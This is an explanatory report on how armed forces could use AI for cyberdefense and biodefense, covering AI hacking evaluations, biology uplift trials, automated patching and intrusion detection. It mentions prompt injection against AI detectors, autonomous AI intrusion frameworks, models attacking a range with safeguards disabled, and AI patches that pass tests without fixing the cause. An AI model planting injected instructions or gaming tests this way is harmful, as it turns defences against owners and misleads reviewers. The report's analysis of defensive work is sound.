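# Military Use of AI for Cyberdefense and Biodefense: What Dedicated Programmes Would Involve

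## What are military cyberdefense and biodefense, and what does AI change?

Military cyberdefense is the work of keeping intruders out of the armed forces' computers and removing those who get in. It covers the networks that carry orders and supply requests, the software inside aircraft, ships and missiles, and classified systems. Military biodefense protects troops, bases and supply lines from disease and toxins, whether they come from nature, an accident or an enemy. In the United States, both jobs belong to the Department of Defense ("the Pentagon"), which executive-branch documents have called the Department of War since September 2025. Those documents also now use "super intelligence" for AI, under an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, but the new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

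AI matters to both fields because it reduces the time and expertise that attackers and defenders need for certain steps. The easiest way to see which steps is to follow one attack and one outbreak from start to finish.

### An intrusion

An attacker who wants a fighter squadron's maintenance records first needs a way in. This can be a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no fix for it exists. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, said in August 2026 that AI agents now do in "minutes and seconds" the reconnaissance and coding that once took months or years, ExecutiveGov reported. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools and operating computers, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.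 Hensley was arguing for faster defences, and testers have measured longer times, closer to hours, on a well-protected network.

Next the intruder spreads, because the first machine rarely holds the records. They look for passwords stored on it, log on to neighbouring machines and work towards an administrator's account, which gives access to the rest. The time from first access to exploitation has fallen from about 100 minutes in 2021 to 30, according to a report by the insurer QBE cited in BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. A defender who reads overnight alerts the next morning is too late to prevent this. The theft may take minutes, and it can easily escape notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. Damage, such as a corrupted parts list, tends to show sooner.

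Discovery can come days or months later, and repair starts only then. Staff take the system offline, close the flaw, change passwords, look for any second way in that the intruder left behind, and restore data from backups. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November 2026 and had the system running again three days later. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had most of the affected applications back by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Neither period includes any time the intruders spent inside before they were discovered.

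### An outbreak on a base

An outbreak develops more slowly than a cyberattack. Suppose a few dozen recruits at a training base inhale a virus at the same assembly. They have no symptoms for several days while the infection incubates. Then the first of them come to the clinic with fever and a cough, which are common among recruits. Each doctor sees two or three of them and sends them back to barracks, where they infect the people in the next bunks.

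These are probably the most damaging days in the sequence, and they are why armed forces pay for biosurveillance, the collection and analysis of data to find outbreaks or biological attacks early. Health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, according to *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center. The report recommends wastewater and air monitoring, along with genetic sequencing, to detect threats sooner.

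The next step is to identify the pathogen. A hospital laboratory can often name a familiar one within a day or so, but an unfamiliar one needs a new test. Nabi (2026) writes in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the US National Biodefense Strategy of 2022 set targets of 30 days for such a test, 90 for repurposing an existing drug and 100 for a vaccine. A respiratory virus that passes from person to person every few days will spread through the barracks long before day 100, so the commander has to contain it without a vaccine by isolating the sick, quarantining their contacts and cancelling departures. These measures also stop the unit from doing its job. If the stockpile holds a suitable medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test against a biological, chemical or similar threat), doctors can start treatment at once. If not, they can offer oxygen, fluids and rest while the research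 goes on.

### Why people discuss the two together

Many AI executives and biosecurity experts now expect more powerful models to force them to secure biology next, after cybersecurity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Much of the worry comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both protection and attack. A model that finds a software flaw for an engineer to fix can also find it for an attacker to exploit. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine.

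Speed matters a lot in both cases, as the two examples show. Most of what needs protecting is civilian. The government systems that attackers hit in autumn 2026 handled services such as export permits, welfare and pensions. A base typically depends on outside suppliers for power and water, and many of its staff live in town and send their children to school there. In the US arrangements Nabi describes, the health department leads on pandemics and the Pentagon on bioweapons, although a virus in a barracks may come from either a pandemic or a bioweapon.

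Repair takes longer in biodefense than in cyberdefense. Engineers can patch ordinary software in hours, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities on that timescale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Weapons software takes longer because patches need testing before an aircraft flies with them. A vaccine has to go through trials and then be manufactured. AI can shorten the design work, but the Belfer Center notes that a promising AI-designed drug still has to pass animal tests and clinical trials. Physical obstacles also slow biological attackers, who need a laboratory, equipment and practical skill, while a hacker needs a computer and access to a model. The Belfer Center considers these physical barriers weaker than they were, but still real.

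Biodefenders must also establish whether an outbreak was an attack at all before asking who was responsible, a step cyberdefenders can skip because someone is behind every intrusion. Nabi argues that the US is wrong to plan for natural and deliberate outbreaks as one category, because surveillance tuned to natural variants would miss a designed pathogen whose genes resemble none on record. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on a threat that does not yet exist, since Nabi grants that current design tools cannot create a pandemic-capable pathogen from scratch. The practical reason for keeping the two together is that sick recruits need the same clinics whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

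### How good AI has become at hacking

AI models' hacking ability was already improving quickly before 2026, and the pace then increased. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attacks on both simulated networks that AISI was then using. It completed a 32-step attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control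 system in 3 of 10.

The simulated company had weak defences, so AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it, and had to obtain the credential of the research division's chief administrator. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had obtained it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments on them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

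It is unclear how far this result carries over to a military network. No security team, human or AI, was watching Zero Energy. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards and, for technical reasons, one Windows protection, and a misconfigured router let the models skip part of the route. The missing defenders seem to be the most important caveat, because round-the-clock monitoring is one of the priorities Hensley set for Air Force networks, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The disabled safeguards are a weaker reason to discount the result. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are especially hard to safeguard, and by December 2025 the gap between them and closed models had already narrowed considerably, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

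Real attacks have been less inventive, but numerous. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about the autumn of 2026, and many reported 30% to 100% more breach activity than a year earlier, according to BolNews. In the campaign against the European Commission, attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a freely available framework in which a language model runs the intrusion largely on its own. Microsoft has since flagged the use of ARTEX by hackers linked to China and North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canadian officials said that many of the underlying techniques and flaws are well known, and that AI mainly lets attackers find and use them more quickly. For now, the everyday danger to a military network is probably an old weakness that has not yet been fixed.

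### How far AI helps a biological attacker

Biology has no comparable record of incidents. As of February 2026, no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. In October, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project by itself. The evidence comes from experiments and AI companies' tests of their own models.

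Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory of whether AI helps novices do biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use AI, in the form of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease as the stand-in.

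Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

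This result does not show that AI doesn't help. So few participants finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The participants were novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer. They did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. The models date from mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

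That last limit matters. For the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned the work correctly and that most of them then failed at the bench. The reanalysis found only 29 with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded. It attributes part of the failure to wrong advice from the models rather than poor lab technique, though Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misdirected participants might have failed anyway. Models' advice has been improving quickly, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A November 2026 trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that two newer models gave novices no material help, but its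 sample was too small to settle much.

AI helps more with written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). AISI reported in December 2025 that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Even in this kind of work, people don't get a model's full ability out of it. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, above the experts' 22%, while recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

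An army also has to worry about state weapons programmes, which already have the trained staff and equipment that the trial's novice volunteers lacked, so it needs to know how much AI helps experts. Anthropic uses two thresholds to assess this. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It passes the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would need to make a new kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, treats the model as having passed the lower threshold, as a precaution, but not the higher one. Biology experts gave the model a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. But Anthropic had already written in June that the preceding model, without its safeguards, "can significantly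 uplift well-resourced threat actors".

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in November that the next version was still below the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. His doubt is fair, since it is unclear what score would count as crossing the threshold. Some of the people asking for help are already professionals. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biological cases, and one of them, a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible, had links to a military research institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Such research can also serve vaccine development, which makes intent hard to judge from outside.

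### What makes a programme "dedicated"

Armed forces can respond to all this by letting each unit buy its own AI tools or by setting up a dedicated programme, which has its own mandate, budget, staff and oversight. A squadron that buys an AI code checker does not have one, even if the checker works well. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is a civilian example of a dedicated programme. The government gave it £100 million, the status of an independent non-profit organisation, and a mission to detect biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures faster, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, nearly all of it as computing, model credits and technical support, so the lab may depend on two companies for most of its resources despite having its own mandate.

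## What can AI do to defend military networks and software?

Cyberdefense starts before any attack, when engineers look for flaws in software and repair them or replace the code. On the live network, defenders watch for break-ins, search for intruders who got past the alarms, set out decoys and stage attacks of their own. AI has a role in all of these tasks, but the public evidence is much better for finding and fixing flaws than for the others. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled tests. Its conclusion is cautious even though the report argues for wide use of AI and received funding from Google's charitable arm.

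### Finding vulnerabilities

The system starts with a program's source code and a way of running it. The standard automated method for finding flaws is fuzzing, which feeds the program millions of slightly altered inputs until one crashes it. Fuzzing works well on code that accepts almost any data, but badly when the input must satisfy strict rules before it reaches the flawed part. A spreadsheet program, for example, first unpacks a compressed file. A random change nearly always corrupts the compressed data, so the program rejects the file before reaching the flawed code.

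A language model can read the code, work out which format the program expects and write a short script that builds a valid file designed to reach the suspicious lines. If the file crashes the program, it is a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that triggers the flaw on demand. Without one, someone has to spend time checking whether the reported flaw is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions swamped them with unconfirmed findings, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

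### Writing and testing patches

To write a patch, the system needs the code, the input that crashes it and the crash report, which shows where the program failed. The model proposes an edit. The system then rebuilds the program, runs the same input to see whether it still crashes, and runs the project's own tests to see whether anything else broke. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. When an edit passes, the system sends it to an engineer.

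Tests can miss a bad patch because they cover only what somebody thought to test. Suppose a malformed file sends a program into an endless loop. A model can add a line that stops the loop after 1,000 rounds, and the program will pass every test. But the cause is still there, and a legitimate file that needs 1,001 rounds no longer opens.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of both tasks is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its civilian health counterpart, ARPA-H. Forty-two teams competed and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Most were handmade imitations of past flaws, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. According to *SoK*, an analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), each team received $85,000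 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits, and its system then worked for about 143 hours without human help. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, and teams lost points for slow or wrong submissions.

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

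DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scored success as a task, including a proof of vulnerability or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, so this is not the cost of a repair. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total during the final, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure is inflated because seven teams worked on the same code, but it leaves out the cost of building the systems. Even so, a military software office could afford it.

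The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these and 11 patches. All the patches were for Java programs. None fixed the six flaws in C, an older language common in the software that runs inside equipment. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers who checked the findings before reporting them reproduced 27, but some did not matter for security because the affected project had never promised to safely handle the kind of input that triggered them.

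To gauge how hard the test was, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing, without any AI, and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing caught 75% of those in C but only 17% of those in Java, where inputs must satisfy more rules. Six of the seven AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, mostly in tasks that showed the system which lines had recently changed. This is encouraging for armed forces, because every update a contractor delivers is a task of that kind.

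Reliability decided much of the ranking. Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, filled about a terabyte of disk space once built for testing, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably disabled two of the leading systems. They estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. A military buyer should therefore probably care as much about the engineers who keep such a system running as about its model.

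The headline numbers make the patches look more reliable than they are. When experts read the patches by hand, they found that 16% to 21% of those from the two top-scoring teams were wrong even though they had passed the automated checks. For two simpler AI tools tried on the same flaws, the share was 38% to 46%. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong along the edges of pictures. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a separate review of 630 AI-written patches found 20% to 40% wrong despite passing automated checks. Newer models presumably do better than those in the competition, which date from 2025 or earlier, but passing the tests still doesn't prove that a patch is right.

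All seven teams published their systems. Chin and colleagues found in March 2026 that hardly anyone outside the original teams could use them, because each depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had since shut down. The winning system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common framework that runs the systems on local computers and caps what they spend. After moving the winning system to OSS-CRS, they found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The framework would suit a classified network with no link to a commercial cloud, provided the network has its own language model.

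The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took on OSS-CRS in April 2026. Woeste reports that the winning team has used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and nine of those vulnerabilities now have fixes. Another finalist, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. The 26 projects include Ghidra, a program for taking software apart that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, released to the public.

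### Mythos Preview and the backlog of repairs

Finding software flaws became much easier in 2026. In April, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability and limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. CSIS says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in old and essential software. It also repeats a report that the model later broke into some of the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours.

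Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, gave a more measured assessment in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Better exploitation also helps defenders, because if a model can turn one flaw into a working break-in and fails with fifty others, engineers know which to fix first.

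In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%, though the true rate may be higher because a ledger can lag behind the work. FuzzingBrain's record looks far better, with 36 of 62 flaws patched, but maintainers can handle 62 reports across 26 projects and may not be able to handle thousands.

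Repair has become the bottleneck because AI speeds up only some of its steps. Someone who knows the program has to confirm the flaw, decide whether it matters, check that the patch does not break anything and publish a new version. Then every organisation that runs the program has to install it. An ARPA-H official told reporters at the challenge that health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The AI systems needed only 45 minutes to write a patch, so making them faster would hardly shorten those delays.

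Meanwhile attackers have the same tools. Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a transition period in which companies harden existing software with AI while attackers use AI to find new flaws in it. A published patch can even help attackers, since comparing the old and new versions reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who installs late is then more exposed than before. (A military agency also has to decide whether to report a flaw at all or keep it secret for its own attacks.)

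Better bug reports would shorten the queue. Chin and colleagues note that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video tool, criticised Google for sending valid bug reports without patches. Woeste suggests that AI systems should check each finding against a project's documentation before reporting it, which would filter out flaws that the project does not regard as security problems. Neither including patches with reports nor filtering the findings would get patches installed faster.

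### Weapons that cannot go offline

Installing a fix is the hardest step for weapons. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in the software of a warship's air-defence radar. The navy may not have the source code, in which case it has to ask the contractor for a fix. The contractor rebuilds the software with tools as old as the radar and tests it on a copy of the hardware, because a security check that adds a few thousandths of a second could make the radar lose a fast target. The engineers also have to test the other systems on the ship that take data from the radar. The crew then has to switch the radar off to install the patch, which it cannot safely do on patrol, so the flaw may stay open until the ship is back in port.

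A wrong patch also does more harm in a military system. A company can restore yesterday's version of its website in minutes, but a crew may discover a bad radar patch only when a missile is on its way. Roughly one in five AI-written patches contains errors, so people have to review the patches, and few engineers understand a thirty-year-old radar.

Until the patch is installed, defenders can reduce the risk of an attack through the flaw. They can disconnect the radar from networks it does not need, filter out the kind of message that triggers the flaw, turn off the affected function, or monitor that part of the system more closely. AI can help write the filter and test it on a simulated copy of the radar. These measures are a compromise, since a disconnected radar also shares less data with the rest of the fleet.

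Newer systems are easier to protect because their designers expected frequent updates. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the US Army continuously scans software on its new command-and-control platform, and that every application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it. Officials say the platform can isolate suspicious software before it spreads.

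### Replacing old code with code proved correct

Formal methods can remove a whole class of software flaws, whereas patching removes them one at a time. They use mathematical proof to show that a program will behave as its designers intend on any input. For example, a radio might receive messages that each begin with a number giving the message's length. If the software doesn't check that number, an attacker can send 10 bytes labelled as 1,000, and the radio will read 990 bytes of memory beyond the message. Testing can catch this only if somebody tries a false length. An engineer using formal methods states the rule that the program must never read past the end of a message, then proves that the new code obeys it for every possible message.

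The work starts with the old code and a precise statement of what its replacement must do, and produces new code with a proof that it meets that statement. Experts take a long time to write such proofs by hand, but a language model can draft both the code and the proof. This is one of the safer uses of AI in the field because a program checks the proof and rejects it if it is faulty, however convincing it looks. The model's mistakes therefore waste time but do not end up in the radio. People can still go wrong in deciding what to prove. For example, a proof that the radio never reads past the end of a message does not protect against a forged order of the correct length.

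DARPA has worked on these tools for more than a decade, and in June 2025 it announced seed funding for toolmakers who team up with defence companies to apply them. It also planned a demonstration with each of the armed services, as Lopez (2025) reports in *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity*. In each demonstration, a team of friendly hackers attacks an existing system, engineers rebuild part of its software with formal methods, and the hackers attack again. The Air Force went first, with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Comparing the two attacks should show how much protection a retrofit adds, which a programme manager needs to know before paying for one.

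### Detecting intrusions

A live network produces a stream of records showing who logged on, which programs started and which machines exchanged data. Older tools compare these records with the traces of known attacks, so they miss new kinds of attack. AI tools learn what is normal for each account and machine, then score departures from it. If a clerk's account opens the squadron's maintenance records at 3 a.m. from a computer it has never used, the event scores high. The user may be an intruder or a clerk on a night shift. A language model can gather and summarise the surrounding records to help an analyst tell which more quickly.

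The Army's best-known AI tool for defending networks is Panoptic Junction, which Army Cyber Command developed. According to the command's own account, *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), the tool studies how a system is built, combines that with intelligence about attackers to identify the most vulnerable points, and automatically directs monitoring tools to watch them. After the prototype, it went into a 12-month pilot with US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and operates against foreign ones (DefenseScoop, *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*). Morgan Adamski, Cyber Command's executive director, said a pilot had improved the detection of adversaries and produced recommendations for hardening networks in real time, according to SC Media.

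Roman gives the prototype's success rate in detecting malicious activity as 87%. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, put it at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites the magazine National Defense. Neither account gives the number of attacks in the test, how well hidden they were or how often the tool raised a false alarm. It is unclear what "success" means, but if the natural reading is right and the tool catches about nine in ten malicious events, the missing false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate.

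### Why a 90% detection rate can still swamp the analysts

A hypothetical network records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers do not describe Panoptic Junction.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 malicious events. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so less than 1% of its alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. With fewer analysts than that, many alerts will go unread, including some of the 90 real ones.

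The cause is the base rate, the share of events that are malicious. When harmless events outnumber malicious ones 100,000 to one, even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than there are attacks. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change to the example | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catch 99% of malicious events instead of 90% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
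| Cut false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Watch only the 1 million events nearest the critical machines, if 80 of the malicious ones are there | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Add a second check that keeps 95% of real alerts and dismisses 99% of false ones | about 86 | 100 | 46% |

A better detection rate barely helps. Watching fewer places helps a good deal but misses the 20 malicious events elsewhere. Panoptic Junction does roughly this when it directs monitoring to the weakest points. The second check helps most, and it suits a language model that can read each alert in context. But the 99% in the table is an optimistic assumption, because the second check may misjudge the same odd-looking but harmless events as the first.

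Grouping events also helps because an intrusion has many steps, and the defender needs to notice only one. If the 100 malicious events belong to five intrusions of 20 steps each, a stricter detector that flags 30% of malicious events would still catch at least one step of a given intrusion 99.9% of the time if the steps were independent. In practice they are not, since an intruder who passes for an administrator at one step tends to pass at the next. But the calculation shows why a defender can often accept a less sensitive detector in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

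For Project Griffin, its pilot of AI agents that respond to attacks, the Army asked for systems that can tell genuine threats from false positives, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). Attackers will try to make that distinction harder. CSIS warns that they can feed a detector misleading data, or plant text in its input that instructs the AI to reveal information or turn the defences against their owner.

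### Hunting for intruders already inside

Threat hunters assume that an intruder has evaded the alarms. They start with an idea of how a particular enemy works, then search weeks of stored records to try to produce a short list of machines to examine. AI helps because it can search far more records than a person can read and link small anomalies that occur days apart.

According to Roman, an Army task force used AI tools to find, in minutes rather than the days older analysis would have taken, enemy infrastructure hidden in domain name system (DNS) traffic. Computers use DNS to look up the address behind a name such as a website's. Nearly every network lets these lookups through, so intruders hide messages to their malware in them. The account does not give the number of false leads the tools produced.

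An AI agent at the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The officer who described it did not specify the workflow, so it may not have been a threat hunt. A similar saving on threat hunts would still matter, because a unit that needs 100 spare hours for each hunt will rarely do one.

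### Deceiving attackers with decoys

A decoy is a fake server, file or password that no honest user has a reason to touch. The designer gives an AI system a map of the network and samples of real material, and the system produces imitations and raises an alarm when somebody uses one. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because hardly any harmless activity involves them. Occasional false alarms come from maintenance tools that scan every machine or users who open the wrong folder.

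Decoy systems fail when they look abandoned. For example, a maintenance database will not fool a careful intruder if no record has changed since March. AI can keep a decoy looking in use by adding invented repair records and plausible emails every day, which few human defenders have time to do.

The Army plans to use AI agents to lure attackers away from its most valuable systems. Pugh said attackers would then "spend down their tokens" elsewhere, referring to the units of text that AI companies charge for. The expense alone is unlikely to deter a state. A run against Zero Energy, the British test network, cost $168, and even ten times that would be trivial for an intelligence service. The defender gains more from the attacker's lost time, and most from being alerted to the attack. The Vanguard USA reported in October that Pugh had given no date for inviting bids.

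### Continuous testing by simulated attack

Armed forces have long used red teams, friendly hackers who attack a network to find its weaknesses. In a purple team, the attackers and defenders work side by side, so each successful attack leads directly to a new alarm or a closed route. An AI version takes a description of the network and a target, such as the chief administrator's account, and tries to reach it. It then reports the route it found and which steps the defenders noticed.

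The Army's GHOSTCREW tool predicts routes of attack for red teams and recommends actions, but the operatives make the final decision, according to FedTech (2025). Roman adds that it lets junior operators draw on the experience of veterans. The next step is to have AI agents do the testing themselves. Pugh wants them to assess the Army's vendors as well as its own network, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. That makes sense because an intruder who cannot get into a base's network may well get into the company that maintains its software.

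Continuous testing is useful because a network changes every day, when somebody adds a laptop or forgets to close an old account, while a human red team might visit once a year. The British test showed that models are now good enough for this work, and at that price a base could afford a run every night. An agent running on a working network could break something, so the riskier tests should be done on a copy. CSIS suggests using digital twins, which are detailed software models of real systems.

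Such testing would also help with the base-rate problem. The testers know which events were theirs, so they can measure how many the detector caught, and analysts can check a sample of the remaining alerts to estimate the false-alarm rate. Testing Panoptic Junction this way on an ordinary working day would provide detection and false-alarm rates to compare with its 90% figure.

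## How has the US military organised AI for cyberdefense?

Several organisations share responsibility for AI in US cyberdefense. Cyber Command has a dedicated AI programme, but most of the networks it protects belong to the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and other parts of the Pentagon. Other offices write the security rules, fund the research and help decide which models are safe to install.

### Who does what

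Suppose a detection tool at an Air Force base flags a login to a maintenance account from an unfamiliar computer. The base's network staff check the alert first. If they suspect an intruder, specialists from the Air Force's cyber command take over. The other services have similar commands, which defend their service's networks and train teams for Cyber Command. Meanwhile, the DoD Cyber Defense Command, a part of Cyber Command that coordinates protection of all military networks, checks whether the intruder has got in elsewhere. It can order the other services to block the route the intruder used.

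If the intruder works for a foreign government, the Cyber National Mission Force, another part of Cyber Command, pursues the group responsible. It studies the group's tools, sometimes by searching allies' networks at their invitation (a "hunt forward" operation), and it can attack the group's computers. The NSA, which shares a head with Cyber Command, contributes intelligence and sets security requirements for classified systems.

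| Organisation | Main job | Part in AI for cyberdefense |
|---|---|---|
| Service cyber commands | Defend each service's networks | Build and buy their own tools, such as the Army's Panoptic Junction |
| DoD Cyber Defense Command | Coordinates the defence of all military networks | A likely user of tools that Cyber Command tries out |
| Cyber National Mission Force | Pursues foreign hackers | Has housed Cyber Command's AI task force since 2024 |
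| NSA | Collects foreign signals intelligence and protects classified systems | Advises on the security of AI models through its AI Security Center |
| Chief information officer (CIO) | Sets rules for computing and cybersecurity across the Pentagon | Regulates AI-written code and sets training standards for cyber staff |
| Super Intelligence Office | Promotes AI across the Pentagon | Supports shared data and AI systems |
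| DARPA | Funds long-range research | Ran the AI Cyber Challenge and now helps to run AI Forge |

The Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 and left its programmes unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). *Pentagon Declares Cybersecurity as "Weapon System" Critical to Modern Warfare* reports that the CIO also looks after the equipment everyone else depends on, and is upgrading undersea cables, fibre networks, satellite links and data centres.

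Several of these organisations buy AI tools, and none of them controls all the money. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations. MeriTalk reported that Cyber Command would get $4.1 billion of that, and the military departments, the NSA and other defence organisations would share the rest.

Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy and the defence secretary's principal cyber adviser, has the best chance of unifying this work. As principal cyber adviser, she directs Cyber Command and can use its budget to promote AI. She also coordinates with the CIO, the AI office and the Pentagon's research office to avoid duplicate work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD cyber strategy will set a ‘clear and specific vision’ for AI* (2026). Sutton called this "a very powerful combination of authorities". However, her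 power over the offices outside Cyber Command looks weaker because she can only coordinate with them.

### From a roadmap to a budget line

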